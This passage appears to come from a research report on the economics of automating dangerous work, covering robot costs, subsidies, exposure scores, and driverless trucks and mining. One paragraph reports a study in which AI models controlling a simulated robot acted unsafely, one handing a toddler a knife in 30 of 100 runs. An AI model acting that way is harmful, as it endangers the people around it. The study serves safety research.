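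But a replacement can pass the test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. The employer's share can reach 1 through fines that go to the government, in which case the worker's family receives nothing. The test also takes the wage as given. Dorman and Boden's argument about unemployment applies here, because a worker with poor alternatives will accept less, and the lower wage makes the machine look too expensive. If two people face the same risk of falling from the same roof, the rule therefore favors replacing the better-paid one.

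The VSL can widen this gap because it rises with income. If a 10 percent difference in income changes the VSL by 6 percent, a VSL of $10 million for someone earning $50,000 becomes about $7.4 million for someone earning $30,000. In lower-middle-income countries, where the projected VSL is far smaller, danger would hardly affect the decision even if the employer paid its full cost.

A low-paid worker who loses a dangerous job to a machine also loses the pay, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the worker is better off. In a similar debate about selling kidneys, Simon Rippon argues that a legal market would put poor people under pressure to sell, so merely having the option could harm them. *Organ Markets, Options, and an Over-Inclusiveness Objection* replies with the case of Miguel, an unemployed man in Acapulco who could earn money in dangerous farm work in California if US law let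 him. On Rippon's reasoning, the officials who keep Miguel out are protecting him from pressure to take the job, a conclusion the paper presents as striking. Miguel's case is a good reason to count lost pay as a harm when a machine takes over a dangerous job, though it does not make the terms of the job fair.

Employers can also keep the worker and make the task safer. If protective equipment costs *g* a year per worker and lowers the risk from *p* to *q*, it pays for itself when

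*g* < *s* × (*p* − *q*) × *V*

This condition does not depend on the worker's wage. In the example, equipment that cost $3,000 and halved the risk would be worth buying for either the $30,000 or the $50,000 worker whenever *s* was above 0.6. Low pay can therefore explain why an employer has not bought a robot, but it does not justify a missing guardrail. An employer who avoids injury costs has little reason to buy a robot or a guardrail.

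### What safety machines cost in Ohio

Ohio's state insurer for injured workers gives employers grants for safety equipment. In *Case studies of robots and automation as health/safety interventions in small manufacturing*, Lowe, Hayden and colleagues (2022) reviewed 63 cases in which employers, nearly all of them small, used these grants to buy robots or other programmable machines. The insurer added two to four dollars for each dollar the employer put in, up to $40,000, and 43 of the 63 projects reached that limit. The equipment cost nearly $12.3 million in total, and the grants covered about a fifth of it.

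| Equipment | Projects | Average cost per project | Cost per affected worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 15 | $77,678 | $5,629 |
| Computer-controlled cutting and machining | 29 | $106,822 | $7,537 |
| Other automated systems | 16 | $128,461 | $10,026 |

The costs are in 2016 dollars. The averages leave out three projects: two robots whose buyers listed 155 and 216 affected workers, and a $5.2 million system for stacking cases of cheese.

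These figures are one-off purchase costs, and an "affected" worker is someone whose work the machine changed and who may well have kept the job, so none of the figures is *c*. Spread over ten years at 5 percent interest, the average robot project costs about $10,000 a year. If it replaced one full-time worker and needed no upkeep, it would cost less than almost any American wage, and danger would be irrelevant to the decision. But the average robot project affected about 14 people, and a machine may take over one repeated movement in the work of all 14 without replacing any of them.

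On the same assumptions, a $40,000 grant lowers the yearly cost by about $5,200. In the worked example, that is slightly more than the employer would save by automating if *s* rose from 0.5 to 1. A subsidy can therefore affect the decision about as much as making the employer pay for all the harm, but taxpayers or other insured firms then bear part of the cost.

Most of the injuries behind these purchases were cuts, sprains and strains. The affected workers had filed 143 compensation claims in the two years before the machines arrived, and the researchers judged that the equipment could plausibly have prevented 104 of them. That is about 4 claims a year for every 100 workers. At Kniesner and Viscusi's value of $98,000 for an injury that causes a missed workday, the harm is roughly $4,000 per worker a year. This is probably too high, since some claims would not have involved a missed day.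 Even so, a rule based only on deaths would leave out most of the reason for buying a factory robot. A fuller version would add the yearly chance of an injury, multiplied by its cost, to *p* × *V*.

The grants were officially for safety, but productivity was also an attraction. In 76 percent of cases the employer described a gain, nearly always because the same output needed fewer people. One worker said a machine "took the place of two guys so they could do other stuff." The program's policy is that no one should lose a job because of a grant, and applicants usually promised to move people to other work. But in their final reports, they rarely described what happened to the hours saved.

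The machines seem to have made the work less physically demanding. At one metal-parts firm, workers had smoothed about 68 parts an hour over a ten-hour shift, making six movements for each part. After a robot arm took over, the score for strain on the arms and hands fell from 18 to 6, while productivity stayed the same. But only 33 of the 63 cases had comparable scores from before and after, and robots generally reduced strain less than the other equipment did.

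All of this evidence comes from reports by employers who had received public money and had reason to call the project a success. Lowe and colleagues also left out about 20 percent of grant recipients because their reports were missing or incomplete. There are too few cases to show whether injury claims fell. Employers seldom reported the full costs of engineering, training and maintenance, so nobody can calculate whether the machines would have paid for themselves without the grant.

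### Cheap robots and expensive installations

Robot prices have fallen quickly since those purchases. In June 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 humanoid, a roughly human-shaped robot, from 39,900 yuan ($5,800) to 29,900 yuan (about $4,350), according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). *人形机器人万元机时代来了* (扶, 2026) reports that the average cost of making a humanoid had fallen by a third, to 100,000 yuan (about $14,500). Renting one in China cost up to 10,000 yuan a day in 2025 and 800 to 1,500 yuan in May 2026.

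At those rates, renting a robot for 250 days costs between $29,000 and $55,000, close to the range of wages in the worked example. But the robot may not be able to do a worker's job. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier, but describes most existing ones as research machines, showpieces or early factory and warehouse workers.

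The robot maker Unitree can get robots at cost, but it still seems to find people the better choice for much of its own factory work. *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* (Chen, 2026), one visitor's account, describes one or two new automated lines in the building that makes the robots' motors, and people running old-fashioned winding machines on the rest of the floor. In its prospectus, the company calls assembly "currently mainly manual." It made almost 32,000 robots in 2025, and at the end of that year all its machinery had a book value of about $1.7 million, or some $50 per robot.

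The price of the robot is only part of *c*. The employer also has to fit it into the workplace, with grippers, guards, conveyors, programming and training, which engineers call integration. Then there is upkeep, and pay for anyone who attends the machine:

*c* = (yearly cost of purchase and integration + yearly running costs) ÷ workers replaced

The last term makes utilization, the share of time the machine is in use, very important. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and integrating it costs another $200,000. Over ten years at 5 percent interest, the employer pays about $38,850 a year, however much the robot is used. These prices and the running costs in the table are invented.

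| Use of the machine | Workers replaced | Yearly running costs | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a shift | 0.5 | $15,000 | $107,700 |
| One shift | 1 | $19,150 | $58,000 |
| Two shifts | 2 | $30,000 | $34,400 |
| Three shifts | 3 | $40,000 | $26,300 |

With one shift, this is the machine in the worked example, and the employer keeps the $30,000 worker. With two shifts, the employer replaces workers on $30,000 if *s* is above 0.44. With three, it replaces them even if their injuries cost it nothing. If the robot itself were free, *c* for a single shift would fall only to about $45,000, still too high for the employer to replace the $30,000 worker.

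Many hazardous tasks are done only occasionally. A factory that sends someone into a tank twice a year cannot keep a tank robot busy, so it will probably keep sending a person long after machines have taken over the steady work nearby. A contractor can spread the cost of one robot across many factories if their tanks are similar enough.

### When labor becomes scarce or expensive

If the rule is roughly right, employers should mechanize faster when workers become harder to get. The end of the bracero program is a good test. The program began bringing Mexican workers to the United States for seasonal jobs in 1942, and by the 1950s it supplied farms with almost half a million of them a year. The US government ended it on the last day of 1964, hoping to raise the pay and employment of American farmworkers.

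*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compares states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none. In the six most dependent states, braceros had made up about a third of seasonal farmworkers. After 1964, wages in those states rose no faster than elsewhere, and farms there did not hire noticeably more Americans. The researchers modeled how much wages would have risen if farmers had kept the same crops and methods, and could statistically reject an increase that large.

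Many farmers bought machines instead. A tomato harvester that roughly doubled output per worker had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers used it. Adoption in California jumped as soon as the braceros left, with no comparable jump in Ohio, where farms had employed hardly any. Cotton picking and sugar beet thinning also became more mechanized where farms had lost more workers.

No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery or pickling cucumbers. Production of all five fell substantially in the affected states compared with the others, and stayed lower. The rule therefore leaves out the possibility that an employer who can find neither a cheap enough worker nor a suitable machine may stop doing the work. If customers then buy from somewhere else, the work and its hazard move there.

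Farmers mechanized to avoid the higher wages they would have had to pay to replace the braceros with other people. Buying harvesters reduced the number of workers they needed, and wages did not rise. The evidence is thinner for some crops than for others, since the tomato figures cover only two states and the sugar beet figures include only one year after the program ended. Clemens and colleagues do not rule out other explanations for the flat wages.

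*Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, provides a more recent test. It finds that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raises robot adoption by US manufacturers by roughly 8 percent relative to the average. If 100 in 10,000 firms would otherwise have adopted robots, about 108 would. The researchers followed about 240,000 firms from 1992 to 2021 and counted a firm as an adopter once it began importing robots (Lichtenberg, *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, 2026). When they compared only firms in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border, the effect was 8.4 percent.

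The border comparison makes it less likely that some other difference between states explains the result. But the study does not follow the workers, so it cannot show whether they lost their jobs or moved to safer ones. Robert Seamans, one of the researchers, cautions in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the finding does not mean minimum wages are harmful in themselves.

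Freeman (2020) reports that in China, too, minimum wages led firms to import more robots between 2001 and 2012, especially large firms and those with a lot of routine work. Dai and Qiu found in *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* that US workplaces also added between $10,328 and $66,808 a year to their information technology budgets in the three years after a large increase in the state minimum wage, and that employment fell slightly.

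Employers that buy robots do not always employ fewer people. In the Chinese study, one robot did the work of about 15 workers on average, yet firms that used robots employed more people, presumably because they sold more. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues, 2022) covered 16 countries and found that rising robot exposure (the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers) slightly reduced the chance of losing a job. The effect was strongest where labor was cheap. In the countries with the most expensive labor, robots made it slightly harder for unemployed people to find work. This fits the idea that employers use robots to replace people mainly where labor is expensive, and more to expand production elsewhere.

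These studies test *w*, and none of them measures danger. In the worked example, a 10 percent raise for the $30,000 worker adds $3,000 to the employer's costs, the same as raising *s* by 0.3, so an employer who responds to the raise should also respond to the increase in *s*. But a higher minimum wage raises the cost of a packer and a roof laborer on the same pay equally, so it gives the employer no reason to automate the roof work first.

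## Which dangerous tasks can AI and robots do now?

An employer can compare the cost of a machine with a worker's wage only if the machine can do the task. Economists usually judge this with AI exposure scores based on written job descriptions. These scores are much better at showing what software can do with information than what a robot can do on a roof, so assessing dangerous work also requires evidence from tests of real and simulated robots and from machines already in use.

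### Building an exposure score

The job descriptions come from O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks, abilities and working conditions in each occupation. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues took its list of tasks and asked whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could reduce the time each one takes. In the version that most researchers use, another language model, GPT-4, did the rating. If *α* is the share of an occupation's tasks that a model could speed up by itself, and *γ* is the share it could speed up with extra software built around it, the occupation's score is

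exposure = *α* + ½(*γ* − *α*)

An occupation with an *α* of 0.3 and a *γ* of 0.7 scores 0.5. The score would be the same whether employers used the saved time to cut jobs or to get more work done.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans used a different method for their AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) score, linking uses of AI, such as recognizing images, to the abilities that an occupation requires. The two scores have a correlation of 0.83 across occupations, but this is partly because both rely on O\*NET.

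### Exposure is lower where conditions are worse

Yu compared both scores with working conditions in 754 US occupations that held 92 percent of the jobs in the national wage survey. The conditions come from 21 O\*NET items in three groups. "Dangerous" covers heights, radiation, infection, hazardous equipment and similar hazards, as well as the need for protective gear. "Dirty" covers outdoor work, noise, extreme temperatures, contaminants, cramped spaces and vibration. "Dull" covers repetition, machine pacing and having little say over one's work. Yu averaged the items within each group, then gave the three groups equal weight in a composite score.

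None of the "dangerous" items covers driving, although vehicles are the leading cause of death at work. In a rough check on 170 occupations, Yu compared the condition scores with deaths per job. The rank correlation was 0.56 for the dangerous score and 0.68 for the dirty score, so the dirty score tracked deaths more closely. The check used deaths from 2024 and job counts from 2021, and it cannot replace a proper fatal injury rate.

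Yu then estimated how conditions vary with exposure among occupations in the same broad family, such as construction or health care:

condition score = family average + *b* × exposure + error

Both scores are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely occupations differ. For the composite, *b* was −0.350 with the language-model score and −0.528 with AIOE. So an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to language models than others in its family had a condition score about a third of a standard deviation lower, meaning fewer of the listed burdens. The pattern held for all three groups of conditions. It was stronger without the family averages (−0.674 and −0.793) because families of office jobs have high exposure and few physical hazards.

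Much of the link reflects physical effort. When Yu compared occupations with similar amounts of climbing, kneeling, bending and standing, the language-model coefficient shrank from −0.343 to −0.093. The starting figure differs slightly because only 736 occupations had complete data. Also adjusting for wages and required education, training and experience barely changed the coefficient.

| Exposure score | Weighting | *b* before adjustment | *b* after all adjustments (95% interval) |
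|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Each occupation equal | −0.350 | −0.095 (−0.214 to 0.023) |
| Language models | By number of jobs | −0.285 | −0.147 (−0.316 to 0.022) |
| AIOE | Each occupation equal | −0.528 | −0.186 (−0.320 to −0.052) |
| AIOE | By number of jobs | −0.425 | −0.264 (−0.468 to −0.060) |

After adjustment, the intervals include zero for the language-model score but not for AIOE. With each occupation counted equally, the language-model score explains only 1.1 percent of the remaining variation in working conditions, and AIOE explains 2.4 percent. An exposure score therefore adds little information about working conditions beyond a simple measure of physical effort. But the adjustment doesn't make any job safer. Climbing, for example, makes a roofer's work both dangerous and hard to hand to a chatbot.

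A newer score that combines theoretical ratings with records of how people use Anthropic's AI models at work shows a similar pattern. It averages 0.205 in the quarter of occupations with the lowest condition scores and 0.012 in the quarter with the highest. Yu warns that this does not independently confirm the pattern, because the score relies partly on the same kind of theoretical rating.

### Forty-one million jobs

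Yu also found that 286 occupations were above the median for bad conditions and at or below the median on both exposure scores. They accounted for 41 million jobs, or 31.6 percent of employment in the sample. The median of their typical annual wages was $45,720. The group includes heavy truck drivers, construction laborers, landscapers, nursing assistants, restaurant cooks and housekeeping cleaners.

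Not all of these 41 million jobs are dangerous. Construction laborers score well above average on all three groups of conditions, but housekeeping cleaners score slightly below average for danger and well below average for dirt. The cleaners qualify because their work is repetitive and closely directed. With stricter cutoffs, Yu keeps only the worst third for conditions and the lowest third on both exposure scores, which leaves 157 occupations with 20 million jobs. The job counts date from May 2021 and omit self-employed people, so they undercount farmers and truckers who own their vehicles.

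The appendix compares the workforce in this group with that of a contrast group, which has better conditions and higher exposure on both scores:

| Share of workers (%) | Worse conditions, lower exposure | Better conditions, higher exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 36.9 | 56.1 |
| Black | 16.2 | 10.9 |
| Asian | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Hispanic | 26.2 | 13.5 |

Hispanic workers' share is almost twice as large in the group with worse conditions. These figures cover only the occupations that Yu could match to 2022 census data. Those are 75 of the 286 occupations in the first group, which hold about two-thirds of its jobs, and 111 of the 286 in the second, which hold about three-quarters. The true shares may therefore differ somewhat.

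### A model that rules out dangerous tasks

Exposure scores ignore what happens when the technology fails. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to add this by splitting 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities. Four language models rated each activity for how well AI could do it, from 0 to 3, and for how bad a failure would be, from 1 (a minor inefficiency) to 5 (injury or death). A fixed table then turned each pair of ratings into an automation index, which is meant to express the chance that AI will take over the whole activity within one to three years:

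| Consequence of failure | Capability 1 | Capability 2 | Capability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 (lawsuits) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 (injury or death) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An activity with a capability rating of 0 also gets zero. A task takes the index of its least automatable activity, so a task scores zero if AI can fully handle four of its five activities but the fifth scores zero. The occupation's index is the average across its tasks, weighted by importance. Data scientists score 0.71 and editors 0.70. Roofers score 0.02, and the miners who bolt tunnel roofs in place score 0.

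These results are not evidence that dangerous jobs resist automation, because Gao and Huang built that assumption into the table. They tested other tables, and the ranking of occupations hardly changed, but none of the alternatives they describe lifts the ban at level 5. A zero can also have other causes. Dishwashers score zero too, more likely because the models rated AI as unable to do the physical work than because they rated the work as potentially deadly.

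To check the ratings, Gao and Huang asked 31 professionals to rate 100 of the activities. The professionals agreed closely with the language models about what AI can do, but much less about the consequences. On the activities where the four models disagreed most, experts in law, management and related fields gave an average risk rating of 2.86, compared with 2.51 from the models. People who may have to answer for a failure seem to take it more seriously, which could slow automation even where the technology works.

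The larger problem is that the consequence rating doesn't separate harm to the worker from harm to other people. A surgeon is fairly safe at work, but a mistake can kill the patient. A logger working alone runs a high risk but endangers hardly anyone else. A machine that replaced the surgeon would put the same patient at risk, while one that replaced the logger might damage only itself if it failed. A ban on automating any task that could cause injury would keep the logger in danger, even though the logger is almost the only person the work could injure.

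Truck drivers endanger both themselves and others. A machine reduces total harm when

worker's risk + risk to others from the worker > residual risk + risk to others from the machine

In an invented example, driving by 100,000 truckers kills 26 of them and 80 other road users each year, or 106 people in total. Driverless trucks that are 40 percent more dangerous to others would kill 112 people over the same amount of driving. Workplace death statistics would still improve, because no drivers would die and most other road users are not at work.

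An AI model can pass a written safety test and still be unsafe when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with control of a simulated robot. The models almost always acted safely in the written scenarios. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a real home.

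### What robots could do in late 2026

Most robots at work are still factory machines that stay in one place. According to Human Resources Director's *How close are robots to replacing human workers?* (2026), companies installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, and about 4.66 million were in operation worldwide. Humanoids were a tiny share of these robots. At a robot competition in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid ran 100 meters in 9.39 seconds, faster than any human. The competition also included 21 events based on paid work, such as connecting cables and sorting packages.

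New software is now making robots somewhat better at practical work. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a robot's arms and hands. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this type. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the right containers, with a success rate of 96 percent. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the line's speed.

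Whether a 96 percent success rate is good enough depends on what happens after a failure. At that rate, a robot will complete ten picks in a row only about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). If it misplaces a bracket, there is a short delay while someone steps in beside the robot to pick it up.

The same model's success rate in laboratory tests varied widely by task. It closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts, moved a hanging cup to a table in 75 percent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52 percent, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The earlier model had never succeeded with the toolbox or the dustpan, so progress has been quick, but a robot that fails at sweeping about half the time is still too unreliable for a cleaning job.

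General-purpose language models can control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) had models operate a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model got five practice runs, kept its notes and code, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded most often, in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

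Success varied widely between tasks. Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model could walk to a target. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into a washing machine. Soft, slippery or awkwardly shaped objects, which are common on construction sites and farms, are still difficult for robots to handle.

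These results may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the three months to November 2026. Robots were still slow, and most tasks tested on real machines remained unsolved. Playground has an interest in the subject because it sells robot testing, but the pace has surprised others too. The roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* devised tasks, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, that he thought would require a sense of touch. Robots did them within months using only cameras.

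### From a car plant to a roof

The robots in the *Scientific American* interview learned from people who steered them through each task hundreds of times. A company can collect such examples in a kitchen or a factory, but it would be much harder to collect hundreds of examples of a tree splitting as it falls. Simulation can supply some of the missing examples. Perlo, Robey and colleagues warn in *Embodied AI* (2025) that models trained in simulation often behave differently in the physical world, which creates a considerable risk of accidents.

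The Mercedes-Benz robots worked indoors with known parts. On a dangerous site, the ground may be steep or wet, the light poor and the air full of dust. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes simulated tests in which noisy or partly blocked camera images lowered the scores of all four leading language models. The losses were between 0.20 and 0.77, which would be tiny if measured on the hundred-point scale used for the overall results, though the article calls this a fatal weakness. Losing feedback on how far a movement had missed its target seems to have hurt more. Without it, success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent, and the average time rose from 32 minutes to 58.

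Speed is another obstacle. When Google DeepMind (2026) presented an earlier version of its robot model in July, the company said its robots still needed to move faster. A slow robot may be acceptable in an empty tunnel but not on a roof, where the contractor has to finish before it rains.

Tests of this size also cannot establish that a robot is safe. Even a robot that succeeds in all 100 trials could have a true failure rate of about 3 percent, because a robot with that rate would still have roughly a 5 percent chance of passing them all. American roofers suffer about one death for every 4 million hours of work. The figures are not directly comparable, since most of a robot's failures would hurt nobody, but a hundred trials provide almost no evidence about accidents that rare. Developers can accept this uncertainty when the robot works alone, but they need far more evidence if it lifts heavy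 loads above people.

For these reasons, the machines that have removed people from danger outdoors are mostly specialized vehicles, and many still have a human driver.

### Trucks without drivers

Driverless freight is the clearest case of AI taking over a task that kills many people. In the spring of 2025, the US company Aurora Innovation began carrying commercial loads on the highway between Dallas and Houston with nobody driving. Its competitor Kodiak had recently started supplying driverless trucks to haul sand on private roads in the West Texas oil fields. Both services began with a few trucks.

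Driverless trucks handle the long, repetitive drive between fixed points, on routes the developer has studied in advance. People still load and secure the cargo, couple trailers, inspect brakes, refuel and deal with breakdowns. They also drive on local streets at either end of the route if the system is not approved for them. Automating the highway drive keeps the truck driver out of high-speed crashes, but workers can still fall from a trailer or be struck in a freight yard, and a mechanic may have to go to the roadside when a truck stops.

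A truck that drives itself may still have a person in the cab. A few weeks after launching its driverless trucks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. An observer who never touches the controls is as exposed to a crash as a driver would be, so while observers are on board, the technology can improve safety only by making crashes less frequent.

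Because truckers' deaths are spread across millions of drivers, only a very large fleet of driverless trucks could prevent many of them. If 1,000 driverless trucks each ran for 7,000 hours a year, they would replace the driving hours of 3,500 full-time workers. At the 2024 fatal injury rate for drivers, that would prevent about one driver's death a year, out of 950. Preventing a tenth of those deaths would take more than 100,000 trucks running the same hours.

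Driverless trucks could affect other people's safety more than truck drivers' safety, for better or worse. Most people killed in US crashes involving large trucks are outside the truck, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A driverless truck that brakes sooner and never gets tired could therefore save more people in cars than in truck cabs. But a flaw in shared software could make the whole fleet more dangerous than human-driven trucks at once.

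Other software helps with paperwork and planning. Yu's example is an assistant that dispatches trucks. It might change how a driver's day is organized without affecting any of the hazards on the road, but it would still raise the occupation's exposure score.

### Roofs and building sites

Construction companies already use robots for narrow, repetitive tasks. Some machines print floor plans onto concrete, and others drill holes in ceilings or finish drywall. TyBot, made by Advanced Construction Robotics, moves along a bridge deck and ties together the steel bars that reinforce the concrete. This saves workers from bending over thousands of times, so it should mainly prevent back injuries. People still set up the machine and lay out much of the steel.

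None of this does much to prevent falls from roofs. The startup Renovate Robotics has built a prototype that lays and nails shingles on the open part of a roof, but roofers also tear off the old covering, replace rotten boards and fit metal around chimneys and edges. These tasks differ from house to house, and some put roofers at the edge, where they can fall. Someone may also have to climb up to install a robot, anchor it and free it when it jams.

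A roofing robot could therefore cut the hours spent on the roof but leave people with only the edge work, where each hour may be more dangerous. Builders can also reduce work on the roof without AI, by assembling sections on the ground and lifting them into place with a crane. Workers must still join the sections at height, and the suspended load adds another danger.

Small contractors do much of this work on short jobs, so even a capable robot would often be idle. Guardrails and harnesses are already available, so technical limits don't explain why some people work on roofs without them.

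### Felling trees from a cab

Logging has the longest record of machines taking over a deadly task. A worker felling a tree with a chainsaw stands at its foot and can be hit by the trunk, a broken branch or a neighboring tree. A feller-buncher grips the trunk, cuts it and lays it down while the operator sits in a reinforced cab. A harvester does the same, then strips the branches and cuts the trunk to length. With both machines the worker is still in the forest, protected mostly by the steel around the cab.

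Jennifer Bell, in *Changes in logging injury rates associated with use of feller-bunchers in West Virginia* (2002), compared workers' compensation claims at logging companies before and after they started using feller-bunchers, and found that injury rates were substantially lower afterward. Comparing each company with itself is better than comparing mechanized firms with those that still rely on chainsaws, because firms on gentle slopes are safer and more likely to buy the machines. But a company may also switch to easier sites when it buys a feller-buncher, or leave the difficult trees to a contractor, and then some of the injuries would move to another employer's records.

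Loggers still had the highest fatal injury rate of any listed US occupation in 2024, long after mechanized felling became common. Heavy vehicles struggle on very steep or soft ground, and some trees are too large for them, so people with chainsaws continue to do the felling in many of the worst places. As machines take over the easier sites, these workers spend more of their time on the harder ones, which can keep their death rate high even if fewer of them die.

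Some companies attach the machines to a winch at the top of the slope so they can reach more terrain. Fewer people then work on foot, but the operator sits in a vehicle that could not stand on the slope without the cable, and their safety depends on it. Operators also have to leave the cab to clear branches and replace cutting chains. Remote control would take the operator off the slope altogether, and it does not require a fully autonomous robot.

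### Fields, tractors and animals

Farm machines have reduced the need for labor more than almost any other technology, but tractor overturns have long been a leading cause of death on American farms. A rollover bar and a seat belt can protect the driver at a small fraction of the cost of an autonomous tractor. Many older tractors have neither.

Satellite steering, now common on large farms, keeps a tractor on a straight line and reduces fatigue and wasted fuel, but the farmer stays in the seat and can still be hurt if the tractor overturns. In 2022 John Deere introduced a tractor that can till a field with no one on board. Tilling suits automation because the field is open, the route is regular and bystanders are rare. The farmer brings the tractor to the field, watches it through a phone or tablet and goes to it when it meets an obstacle it cannot identify.

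Driverless tractors are easiest to use on large, flat grain farms. Small hill farms have steeper ground and fewer hours of work over which to spread the cost, so the tractors most likely to tip over may be among the last to be replaced by driverless ones.

How well machines can harvest depends heavily on the crop. Machines have long picked tomatoes for canning, which can be bred to ripen together and survive rough handling. Strawberries bruise and ripen at different times, and companies are still trying to build robots that can pick them as cheaply and gently as people. Pickers spend long days bent over in the heat, and the harm is often back pain or illness.

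On dairy farms, robots already do much of the milking, a daily task in which cows can kick or crush people. The cows walk into a stall, and a robot arm attaches the milking cups. Farmers still have to treat sick animals, help with births and move cattle that refuse to go, which is when the animals are least predictable.

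## What has automation changed in mines?

Mines have gone further than farms or building sites in taking drivers out of heavy vehicles, partly because one company controls an open-pit mine. It owns the roads, trains everyone who drives on them and decides which vehicles may enter, so driverless trucks do not share space with strangers as they would on a public road. The first commercial fleets for autonomous haulage started work in Chile and Australia in 2008, using driverless trucks to carry ore and waste rock in surface mines. Underground mines have automated less, and robots have barely reached the tens of millions of people who mine on a small scale, often by hand.

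### How a driverless pit works

Engineers begin with a digital map of the mine's roads. For each trip, the control software assigns a driverless truck a path between the digger and the dumping point and reserves a stretch of road ahead of it. The truck follows the path by satellite positioning and checks for obstacles with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It brakes if something enters its reserved stretch and stops if it loses its network connection.

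Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, describe trucks whose sensors could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a vehicle, and detection systems that worked poorly in reverse. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, funded their study, which included visits to ten mines in four countries.

Safety therefore depends heavily on keeping people away from the trucks, which run in an exclusion zone with controlled entry. Water carts, bulldozers and pickups that work there have a screen that shows their drivers where the trucks are about to go, and equipment that creates a virtual safety bubble around the vehicle. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort.

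Controllers supervise driverless trucks from a room at the mine or in a distant city. At the Heidaigou coal mine in China, an operator in an office uses a joystick to control a 700-metric-ton shovel that loads the trucks, according to China Daily's *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (2025). The mine's 17 driverless trucks carried safety officers in their cabs until May 2023.

### How many trucks?

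GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. The count includes autonomy-ready trucks, which may still have drivers. A year earlier the total was 3,832, with 2,090 in China, according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025). China accounted for about 95 percent of the growth. In 2024 China had 562 autonomous haul trucks, fewer than Australia's 927, according to Mining Technology.

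Manufacturers also publish totals. Komatsu put its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class into service in April (Komatsu, 2026). The Chinese supplier CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 trucks by August (Gonzalez, 2026), and its competitor Eacon claimed more than 1,500 installations on battery-electric trucks by October (Edstrom, 2026). The trade publication Skillings puts Caterpillar's total at nearly 700 (Rollins, 2026). These figures cannot be added together to estimate the world fleet, because some count shipments and others count installations or trucks in service.

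### What the safety figures measure

Powered haulage, which covers conveyors as well as vehicles, causes about half of US mining deaths. NIOSH's *Haul Truck Research Roadmap Report 2020* (2020) attributes 14 of 28 deaths to it in 2017 and 13 of 27 in 2018. Haul trucks were involved in six deaths each year. Even if driverless trucks had prevented all twelve, total mining deaths over the two years would have fallen by only 22 percent. Many haul truck deaths seem preventable, since drivers lost control of the truck in 42 percent of 152 fatal cases between 1995 and 2014.

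Writers on driverless trucks often cite a rate of 0.27 near-miss collisions per million truck hours at automated mines, against 2.76 at mines with drivers. Krishnan (2026), also in Skillings, credits the figures to a technical assessment from the US government's health agency. That assessment is Haight and Burgess-Limerick's study, and they got the figures from the mining company Rio Tinto, which was comparing its own mines. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, trace the comparison to a presentation that a Rio Tinto manager gave at an Australian forum on collision avoidance in 2023.

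About half of Rio Tinto's surface mines used driverless trucks, and most of those mines were in Australia. The comparison between those mines and the others may therefore partly reflect differences between countries in roads, weather or supervision rather than automation, as Haight and Burgess-Limerick acknowledge.

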